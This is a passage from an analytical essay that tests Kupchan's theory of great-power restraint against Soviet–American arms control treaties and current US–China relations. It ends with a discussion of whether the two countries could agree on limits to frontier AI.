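In his interview with Georgetown University, Kupchan says he expects a more regional world, in which each region follows its own rules and several concerts oversee the regions. He wants governments to build the new order before another great-power war.

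The idea of a great-power club has also come up in Washington. In December 2025 the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution noted that it dropped its predecessors' explicit focus on competition among major powers. Defense One (2025) reported that a longer version proposed a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. Unlike the G7, the group would not require its members to be rich or democratic. According to Sharma's *US Considering New ‘Core-5’ Grouping With Russia, China, India And Japan* (2025), the White House denied the report, so the Core 5 is not established American policy.

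The reported list matches Haass and Kupchan's, except that it leaves out the European Union. The omission is strange by their standard of power and influence, since they put the EU's economy at about $19 trillion in 2021. It also changes what such a group might do. Defense One reported that the same document discussed pulling some countries away from the EU, whereas Haass and Kupchan wanted the great powers to encourage regional integration and deliberately rejected spheres of influence.

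Great powers can restrain themselves toward one another at the expense of weaker countries. Austria, Prussia and Russia avoided fighting each other in 1772 by dividing up parts of Poland. Stacie Goddard, who reviewed Kupchan's book in 2012, described this danger in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay. She argued that Trump wanted great-power "collusion," with strongmen managing the world together, and compared it to the Concert of Europe.

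## Soviet–American arms control: restraint between incompatible social orders

Haass and Kupchan want rival powers to consult about almost anything that could lead to war. From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union held narrower talks on limiting particular weapons, while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against the other.

American and Soviet societies differed on nearly everything Kupchan looks at. The United States had private companies, contested elections and a free press, while the Soviet Union had state-owned factories, one-party rule and censored news. If they could still limit their weapons and keep to the limits, this form of restraint does not require compatible social orders.

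### Why Kupchan leaves out the Cold War

Kupchan excludes the Soviet–American "long peace" from his cases because he attributes it mainly to deterrence. His diagram of relations between states does include a stage called "contingent cooperation", just before rapprochement, in which rivals keep bargains as long as the other side does but still see each other as threats. He also discusses scholars, such as Charles Glaser, who treat arms control as a way to signal peaceful intentions. In Kupchan's view, their work explains only why states avoid war, while he wants to know why some become friends.

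This scope is reasonable for a book about friendship, but it means Kupchan never tested his conditions on rivals who remained rivals and agreed to limit one weapon. All twenty of his cases are relationships that at some point moved beyond contingent cooperation or tried to. That includes the Sino-Soviet split, because China and the Soviet Union were attempting a close partnership. His evidence therefore does not show that an arms treaty between rivals must fail.

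### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Arms races are puzzling because both sides pay for weapons that often leave the balance between them unchanged. The usual explanation is that they don't agree to stop because each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds this incomplete, since a government could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance, and while confirming that a base has no banned missiles, they may learn how to attack it.

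A deal therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. For transparency, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. For security, monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, it will comply when

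*p* × 20 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 30

so *p* must be at least 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 to the inspecting side. Satellites and spies provide some chance of detection without anyone's permission. Each further 10 percentage points requires inspections, which expose military secrets. The inspecting side will keep the deal only while those secrets are worth no more than 20 to it.

| Detection without inspectors | Value of secrets exposed per extra 10 points | Highest detection that is still safe | Result |
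|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Does not matter | No inspections needed | Deal without inspectors |
| 30% | 3 | About 97% | Deal with inspectors |
| 30% | 8 | 55% | No deal |

In the last row, the inspected state can safely allow detection of only 55%, but its rival needs 60%, so they can't make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections exposed no secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. The two sides would not need to trust each other or know each other's long-term aims. In Kupchan's account, by contrast, friendship depends entirely on what each side comes to believe about the other.

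In the model, social differences matter because they affect how much a government keeps secret. Inspections are riskier for a government that conceals the state of its economy and runs its own weapons plants, because a visit to one site may reveal much else. They are less risky where newspapers have already published much of what an inspector could find. The type of weapon also matters, since warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods, while cyber weapons are hard to tell from ordinary software. Limits on AI would face the same difficulty as limits on cyber weapons.

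Arms control is rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year, including those that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These three cases are important because their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all that spending, and three selected cases can't establish how often the trade-off prevents agreement elsewhere.

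Open societies can also have secrets that are dangerous to reveal, though probably fewer than closed ones. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to verify any limits on armies and air forces. Britain refused because inspections would have revealed how weak its forces were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard." Britain and France did join the treaties limiting battleships, which spies and journalists could count from outside the dockyards.

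### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and allow inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused inspections. American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in some of their own plants either. A few years later, American satellites could reliably photograph missile silos and submarines, so the two governments no longer needed inspectors to count them.

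Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years. The two governments also feared that effective defenses against these missiles would set off a race to build enough missiles to overwhelm them, and might tempt a protected country to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore restricted each country to two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors at each. The two governments reduced this to one site each in 1974.

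Neither agreement required goodwill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating limits: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilizing the military balance, and to gain an advantage. Maurer argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty.

Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other technical equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide what it was meant to observe. Because of Soviet secrecy, the United States could count silos by satellite but not missiles stored elsewhere or the warheads inside missiles, so the interim agreement limited launchers. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals kept rising.

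The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that was too big for even a closed government to hide. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide a missile defense. Soviet officials denied for years that the radar violated the treaty, then admitted in 1989 that it did and agreed to dismantle it.

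### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use in them for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up very little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which hid weapons research behind civilian work on vaccines and drugs. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider program.

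In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992.

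Closed government mattered more here than in any of the other agreements. Democracies can also keep large secrets, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb, but it did so for only about three years, during a world war. It is hard to imagine a country with independent newspapers, doctors and courts blaming those deaths on meat for more than a decade.

Coe and Vaynman's theory only partly fits the convention. Their model predicts no deal when neither satellites nor acceptable inspections can catch cheating, yet the two superpowers made one. Coe and Vaynman could reply that Washington accepted weak monitoring because it thought these weapons hardly mattered. The model does correctly predict that a poorly monitored government would cheat to keep a weapon it valued.

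The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards*, argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The case also supports this argument, but hostile intentions only partly explain why the convention still has no inspectors. In 1991 the US government also opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on defenses against biological attack.

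### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Many traveled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not track them. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet government refused.

American officials then worked out that their own proposal would let Soviet inspectors ask to enter plants that made stealth aircraft or advanced radar. Critics joked that the inspectors could even visit the factory that made Froot Loops. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

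The negotiators instead settled on inspections of declared missile bases and continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet plant was technically difficult to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers designed a scanner that measured the second stage through its container, so inspectors could identify a banned missile without learning much about the permitted one.

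Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose how disorganized they were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army but do little to weaken the country.

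Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846, a total of 2,692.

The Soviet social order had barely changed when Gorbachev accepted the inspections. The Communist Party still had a monopoly on power, and the state still owned almost all industry. But he had started to relax censorship, and his willingness to let foreigners see Soviet weaknesses was part of the same policy. The treaty seems to have required a somewhat more open Soviet government, but not a society more like America's.

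Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival country can also lead to arms control, because it makes the rival's intentions harder to predict. American leaders who are 90% sure that Moscow will cheat see no point in negotiating, but if a new Soviet leader makes them only 50% sure, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth trying. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks such doubts helped produce the treaty. But political upheaval is much more common than arms control, so at most it creates an opportunity for an agreement.

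### How long the restraint lasted

The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the INF Treaty would have banned. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Critics can reasonably call this kind of restraint brittle, since neither side ever stopped preparing for the treaties to fail.

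Still, the ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31. That is nearly as long as the 33 years the Concert of Europe lasted on the strict reading. But the treaties restrained much less, and the INF Treaty was in trouble well before it ended.

The National Institute for Public Policy adds that Washington tends to keep following agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty partly fits this pattern, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty for another five years. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because the United States complained, stayed in the ABM Treaty, and eventually got the radar removed.

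### Why each agreement ended

Strategic interest explains the end of the ABM Treaty better than incompatible social orders do. The treaty survived the most hostile years of the 1980s, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it in order to build defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran. By then Russia had private companies and an elected president, its relations with Washington were unusually good, and the two societies were more alike than they had been since 1917. If incompatible social orders had made these agreements fragile, the treaty should have become safer after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States faced threats that the treaty did not cover, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for withdrawing. Moscow responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range missiles that had never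 taken effect.

The INF Treaty ended for more mixed reasons. The United States accused Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither government had inspectors in the other's factories when the dispute began. Russia's increasingly closed government probably made a secret program easier. But both countries also had a strategic reason to want to leave the treaty. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries had missiles that the treaty prohibited Russia from having, and American officials pointed to China's large arsenal of them. Neither side's motive had much to do with the other's economic system or which classes held power there.

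New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year later, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

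In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that Washington never formally answered. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated," according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026).

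Other American officials gave strategic reasons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States. He also told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" because China was quickly building up its arsenal (RFE/RL, 2026).

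Russia's domestic politics contributed indirectly. Putin faced few checks at home when he decided to invade Ukraine, and the invasion wrecked the relationship that inspections depended on. This supports Kupchan's condition of institutionalized restraint, but it offers little evidence about compatible social orders and does not explain why Washington let a Russian offer lapse.

Coe and Vaynman can't easily explain that decision either. They treat monitoring as the main obstacle and assume that the two sides can divide the benefits of a deal, but Washington objected mostly to the terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be willing to make a deal before verification matters, and that today they do not seem willing.

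Some restraint continued without a treaty. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Almost nothing supports this conditional cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without the treaty's information exchanges and consultative commission, each side is more likely to plan for the worst. In August 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good") that Washington was still refusing to discuss keeping the limits.

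The American position now depends partly on China, which never joined any of the missile treaties. Chinese officials say they will not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage. They say the United States and Russia, which together hold about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, should make cuts first. Trump has been less firm than his officials. In January 2026 he said he would like China to join a new treaty but would make a deal with Russia alone.

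## The United States and China measured against the three conditions

Kupchan wrote near the end of his 2010 book that the differences in social order and culture between the United States and China do not make rapprochement futile, but that it is "unlikely to occur as easily and extend as fully" as it did between Britain and the United States. In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Stacie Goddard calls this "rather vague." Officials in Washington can learn from it that culture matters, but not how much or what they could do about it.

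The judgment also fits poorly with the rest of the book. Kupchan calls compatible social orders and cultural commonality necessary for stable peace. If the United States and China lack either one, his theory predicts that reconciliation will fail, not that it will be slower or shallower. If they could reconcile without it, that condition would be helpful but not necessary. He can avoid the contradiction only if the two countries partly meet both conditions.

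Kupchan hoped for more from China and Japan, which he thought might anchor an East Asian community better than the United States could. In his 2010 talk, he said that unless they did "a little bit of what France and Germany did," East Asia would stay divided. Their relations have since worsened. In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could justify using force. China responded by telling its citizens to avoid traveling to Japan and by restricting trade. China now gets along better with the United States than with Japan.

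### Checks on the two leaders

The V-Dem Institute's liberal democracy index uses ratings from several thousand experts to score governments from 0 to 1 on free elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. For 2024 it put the United States at about 0.75 and China at about 0.04. In its report on 2025, V-Dem cut the American score by roughly a quarter and stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy, mainly because Congress was doing less to check the president. The American score is still far higher than China's.

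Experts' ratings can reflect their mood as well as the facts. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have pointed out that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little of the worldwide decline that experts reported. The index also measures more than Kupchan's condition requires, because an agreement between rivals depends mainly on who could hold each leader to it.

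Fewer people in China can restrain the top leader than a decade ago. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit of two five-year terms on the presidency. Xi Jinping's power comes mostly from leading the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission, and neither post had a formal term limit. But the presidential limit had supported the expectation that leaders would step down after about ten years, as Hu Jintao did. Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022. The party expelled one of the commission's two vice-chairmen in October 2025, and the authorities announced an investigation of the other in January 2026.

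Jessica Weeks found that autocrats can make credible threats when senior colleagues can remove them. China under Hu fitted that description fairly well. Xi controls appointments and the security services much more tightly, so his colleagues would have trouble organizing against him. Foreigners can't be sure of this, however, because a purge can indicate either complete control or resistance.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss studied a different audience, the Chinese public. She argued that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests to convince foreign governments that China's leadership would be in danger at home if it backed down. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let crowds attack the US embassy in Beijing. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they prevented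 protests, which made it easier to compromise.

Weiss and Allan Dafoe later ran survey experiments in China on territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government justified it by promising future success. So a Chinese leader who wants to show restraint can probably justify it to the public. The experiments did not test whether the public would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, which matters more for Kupchan's theory.

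In the United States, President Donald Trump has dismissed members of independent commissions and withheld money that Congress had approved. Opponents have challenged him in court, with mixed results. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, 6–3, that the emergency law he had used to impose many of his tariffs, including some on Chinese goods, did not authorize tariffs. He has since turned to other laws. In late November his administration announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

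Weak checks can make conciliation easier. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it until the parties completed a deal a year later. This avoided a quarrel with Beijing. But the same weak checks would let the next president reverse concessions to China just as easily.

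Both leaders now present the relationship as their personal achievement. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Institutionalized restraint is supposed to provide assurance regardless of who is in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had lost ground in the midterm elections shortly before the meeting.

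The United States meets Kupchan's first condition better than China does, but its elections and courts make its present friendliness less dependable. Chinese specialists seem to understand this. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an article in the American journal of that name, describes a tacit consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before. China is therefore trying to secure trade deals and other gains that a future president might want to keep.

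### Who holds power and wealth

Class is the hardest of Kupchan's three dimensions of social order to apply here, because neither country has an aristocracy. Income is about equally concentrated in the two countries. The richest tenth receives between 40% and 50% of pre-tax income in each, according to World Inequality Database estimates.

The countries differ more in how wealth relates to political power. American billionaires can finance candidates, buy newspapers and sue the government. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, including many business owners, but its leaders can ruin any of those owners. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the world's largest share sale, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. Party officials are the dominant group in China, and they have no close American counterpart.

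The two countries also differ in the social and political standing of their ethnic and religious groups. Han Chinese make up about 91% of China's population, and the Politburo that the Communist Party chose in 2022 consists entirely of Han men. In the 2020 US census, 58% of people identified as white and not Hispanic, and members of minorities have held the country's highest offices. The Chinese Communist Party requires its members to be atheists, while nearly nine in ten members of the US Congress are Christian.

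These differences would severely strain a political union, as they did between Singapore and Malaysia. They matter much less between separate countries, but they still have some effect on relations. Starting in 2017, China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Since 2022, American law has barred goods from the region unless importers can show that they were made without forced labor.

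Production is where the two social orders have moved closer together. In China, state-owned firms account for roughly a quarter of output, the state owns the largest banks, and many private companies have party cells. The United States long criticized such arrangements, but in 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over some decisions. Chinese authorities hold similar shares in several internet companies.

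This convergence probably makes the two social orders less compatible. As Stephen Rock argued, similar economies often compete for the same customers. Both governments now support their own chipmakers and miners to depend less on each other. The Pentagon also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price, so if cheap Chinese rare earths push the market price below that minimum, the American government must pay the difference. Closer trade would then directly hurt a company in which the government is the largest shareholder.

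### Who gains from closer trade

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on mutual tariff cuts. Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) puts the goods affected at $30 billion, or 14.5% of trade between the two countries. Veja's *China adia tarifas contra os EUA e prolonga acordo comercial até janeiro* (2026) puts them at $60 billion, including about $17 billion in American farm products, and adds that the package was still unfinished in November. The figures are consistent if each side is to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The accounts disagree about soybeans, which Veja lists in the package and the Cyprus Mail says China deliberately left out.

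| Group | Likely effect of freer trade |
|---|---|
| American farmers and coal producers | More sales to China |
| American shoppers | Cheaper toys and small appliances |
| American factories making similar goods | More competition |
| American rare-earth miners | Lower prices for what they produce |
| Chinese exporters | Easier access to a large market |
| Chinese chipmakers | More competition if American chips enter freely |

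Americans who lost out from trade with China have not forgotten it. Economists who studied the rise in Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011 estimated that it eliminated at least two million American jobs, many of them in a few hard-hit regions. Candidates from both parties have since campaigned against trade with China, while American companies that profit from China lobby for it. The heads of Apple, Nvidia and Tesla attended the state dinner for Xi, according to the Cyprus Mail.

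The two governments have so far limited the tariff cuts to goods with no security importance, so they have mostly avoided offending powerful groups at home. Advanced chips are more contentious. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has opposed strict export controls on them, abruptly resigned in November over what The Straits Times describes as a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Minval Politika reports that Beijing saw Huang's removal as a coordinated attack by Washington insiders who want a harder policy toward China.

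Whatever the facts of that affair, it is the kind of domestic fight Kupchan would expect. But unlike the Syrian landowners in his examples, who feared for their own estates, American opponents of chip sales mostly worry about giving China military and economic power. That strategic objection would remain even if the two countries had identical social orders.

### Culture and public opinion

The United States and China have little in common by Kupchan's measures of ethnicity, race and religion. Some American officials have said openly that these differences matter. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's head of policy planning, said that the United States would for the first time face a great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian," although Japan had been one earlier.

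The political scientist Graham Allison emphasizes ideas more than ancestry. He thinks "civilizational incompatibility" makes it harder for the United States and China to reconcile, because they think differently about the state, economics, the individual, relations among nations and time. Americans, for example, tend to see government as a necessary evil.

East Asia gives good reasons to doubt that culture decides whether countries can reach a stable peace. Most people in Taiwan have Chinese ancestors and speak Mandarin, yet Beijing threatens the island with force. The United States has close ties with South Korea, a country it never conquered and with which it shares little ancestry. Their alliance has lasted more than seventy years, and neither country plans for war with the other. This weakens a reply Kupchan could make, that the alliance depends on a common enemy.

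American opinion of China has also changed much faster than culture can. Gallup found 72% of Americans favorable toward China in early 1989 and 34% that August, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found 77% unfavorable, down from 81% a year earlier, while the share calling China an enemy fell from 42% to 33%. Later that year, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% of Americans favored friendly cooperation with China, up from 40% in 2024.

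Chinese opinion is harder to measure because respondents may hesitate to contradict the government. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy asks people to rate other countries from 1 to 5. The United States averaged below 2 in 2024 and somewhat above 2 in 2025, still far behind Russia. The two publics remain wary of each other, but both warmed slightly while their ethnic and religious makeup stayed the same. Events and what leaders say about them seem to explain these short-term changes better than ethnicity or religion does.

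Personal contact has decreased. According to the Institute of International Education, the United States had about 372,000 Chinese students in 2019–20 and 266,000 in 2024–25. The number of Americans studying in China fell from more than 11,000 before the pandemic to 469 in 2022–23, but has since risen a little. In 2023 Xi invited 50,000 young Americans to visit over five years. In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 would be welcome.

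### Which of the four phases have they reached?

The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 does not resemble the concession that opens Kupchan's first phase, which requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Either government could abandon the truce within days. According to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), the two sides paused tariffs for a year, and China deferred new limits on rare-earth exports and promised to resume buying American soybeans.

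The extensions have been even more tentative. In November 2026 the two governments prolonged the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China also left its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China has suspended the restrictions without eliminating them and still prohibits exports to American military users. Britain, by contrast, permanently recognized the Monroe Doctrine in 1896.

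Some American concessions look more substantial. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk firm, who thinks China has gained from the American position on Taiwan and from looser technology controls, while the United States has gained nothing strategically. Trump may have intended these steps as a peace offering, but concessions made under pressure are little evidence of goodwill, and Chinese leaders have reason to attribute these to their own leverage. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2025 its export controls helped force Washington to back down, according to The Business Times.

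Reciprocity, which marks the second phase, is patchy. By November 2026 China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged Beijing to "fully and immediately" carry out its Busan commitments, The National reports, and American officials were keeping a list of them. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, and Beijing said this broke the two leaders' understandings.

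The leaders meet often. They held summits in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. They also created a Board of Trade to handle routine disputes, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability," but Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the plan's contents and timetable remain unspecified.

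In some ways, the relationship has gone through Kupchan's phases in the wrong order. American trade in goods with China grew from less than $5 billion in 1980 to about $690 billion in 2022, and millions of students, tourists and business people traveled between the two countries. Kupchan places that kind of integration in the third phase, after the two sides have settled their main political disputes. The United States and China never settled theirs, even as trade grew. This supports his claim that commerce alone does not reconcile rivals.

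Integration now seems to be reversing. American imports from China fell by about 30% in 2025. In early December 2026, Sky News Arabia reported that the US government had warned that new Chinese regulations could lead to the seizure of assets from companies that complied with American sanctions, and could prevent some managers from leaving China. Beijing accused Washington of a double standard.

The language of the fourth phase is present, but it mostly describes the relationship between two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and praised their "very special relationship," whereas Roosevelt and his contemporaries spoke of kinship between the British and American peoples. Official terminology has also become warmer, moving from "strategic competition" to "constructive strategic stability." But as Minval Politika explains, the newer phrase comes from the doctrine of nuclear deterrence,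 in which two sides keep the peace because each could destroy the other. Such a peace is not stable in Kupchan's sense.

The military signs are clearer. In December 2025 Washington approved about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and China responded with large exercises around the island. Both armed forces are preparing for a war there, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. The Straits Times calls the present relationship a "fragile rapprochement," using "rapprochement" in its ordinary sense of improved relations. In Kupchan's terms, the relationship is closer to contingent cooperation, the stage before rapprochement.

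### Ideological contest or ordinary rivalry?

Scholars disagree about whether the US–Chinese rivalry comes from the two countries' political systems or from their power. Aaron Friedberg, in *Getting China Wrong* (2022), stresses the system, arguing that the Communist Party sees liberal ideas as a threat to its rule and so would remain hostile to an American-led order however generously Washington treated it. One good piece of evidence for this is Document No. 9, an internal party directive from 2013 that listed constitutional democracy and Western ideas of press freedom among the dangers officials had to resist.

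Realists expect a powerful China to compete with the United States whatever its form of government. Freeman, in *The United States and China*, summarizes the strictest version of this view, which holds that a great power cannot rise peacefully. Others, who speak of a "Thucydides trap," consider war between the two countries more likely than not, but still avoidable. The phrase refers to Thucydides' account of how Sparta's fear of a growing Athens led to war. Allison, who popularized the phrase, argues that a change in power creates the danger and cultural differences add to it.

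Weiss takes a middle position. In her 2019 article "A World Safe for Autocracy?" she argued that Beijing mainly wants to protect its rule at home, not to spread its system abroad. Its technology and loans may still help other autocrats, but she does not think this requires an ideological struggle like the one the United States waged against the Soviet Union.

The history of US–Chinese relations is hard to explain by ideology alone. When President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, Mao's China was much further from the United States ideologically than Xi's China is now. It had almost no private business and was still going through the Cultural Revolution. Yet the two governments cooperated against the Soviet Union for most of the next two decades and shared intelligence on Soviet missile tests.

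Power alone doesn't explain everything either. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them economically, and the US government put tariffs on Japanese electronics and pressed Japan to limit its chip exports. But the dispute never became military. Japan was both a democracy and an American ally with US troops on its soil, so it is hard to say whether democracy or the alliance mattered more.

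The last two years are another rough test. Trump has largely stopped describing the relationship as a contest between democracy and autocracy, and by V-Dem's measure the gap between the two regimes has narrowed. The atmosphere improved, which suggests that ideological language had worsened relations, but the disputes over chips, rare earths and Taiwan continued.

Taiwan's democracy did not start the dispute with Beijing, which claimed the island just as firmly when Chiang Kai-shek ruled it as a dictator. But it may give the Communist Party an ideological reason to want control of the island as well, since a successful Chinese-speaking democracy undermines the party's argument that such a system would not suit China.

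## Whether US–Chinese differences rule out restraint over frontier AI

A pessimist could turn Kupchan's theory into an argument against any lasting agreement on frontier AI:

1. Durable restraint between great powers requires compatible social orders and a common culture.
2. The United States and China have neither.
3. Restraint over frontier AI is restraint of that kind.
4. Therefore, the United States and China cannot durably restrain themselves over frontier AI.

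The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Kupchan defends the premise about social orders and culture only for stable peace. The Concert of Europe and the Soviet–American treaties are both evidence against extending it to rivals who remain wary of each other. The premise about the United States and China is roughly right, and Xi Jinping accepts most of it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said the two countries have different histories, cultures, social systems and development paths, though he added that both peoples want a better life.

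The remaining claim, that limits on AI are the same kind of restraint as friendship, is hard to assess in general because "restraint over frontier AI" can mean very different things. It could mean a telephone line for reporting accidents, which two enemies can share, or a joint laboratory, which they would find much harder to share.

### What each arrangement would demand

Kupchan did not apply his theory to AI in this way, so the table below is an inference from it.

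| Arrangement | Transparency | Credible promises | Societal integration | Shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Little; each side chooses what to report | A promise to answer and not to lie | None | None |
| Shared ban on one use | Little if neither side wants the use, otherwise a lot | Yes | None | None |
| Verified limits on training or deployment | A lot | Yes, though inspection can replace some of them | Little, mostly among inspectors and engineers | None |
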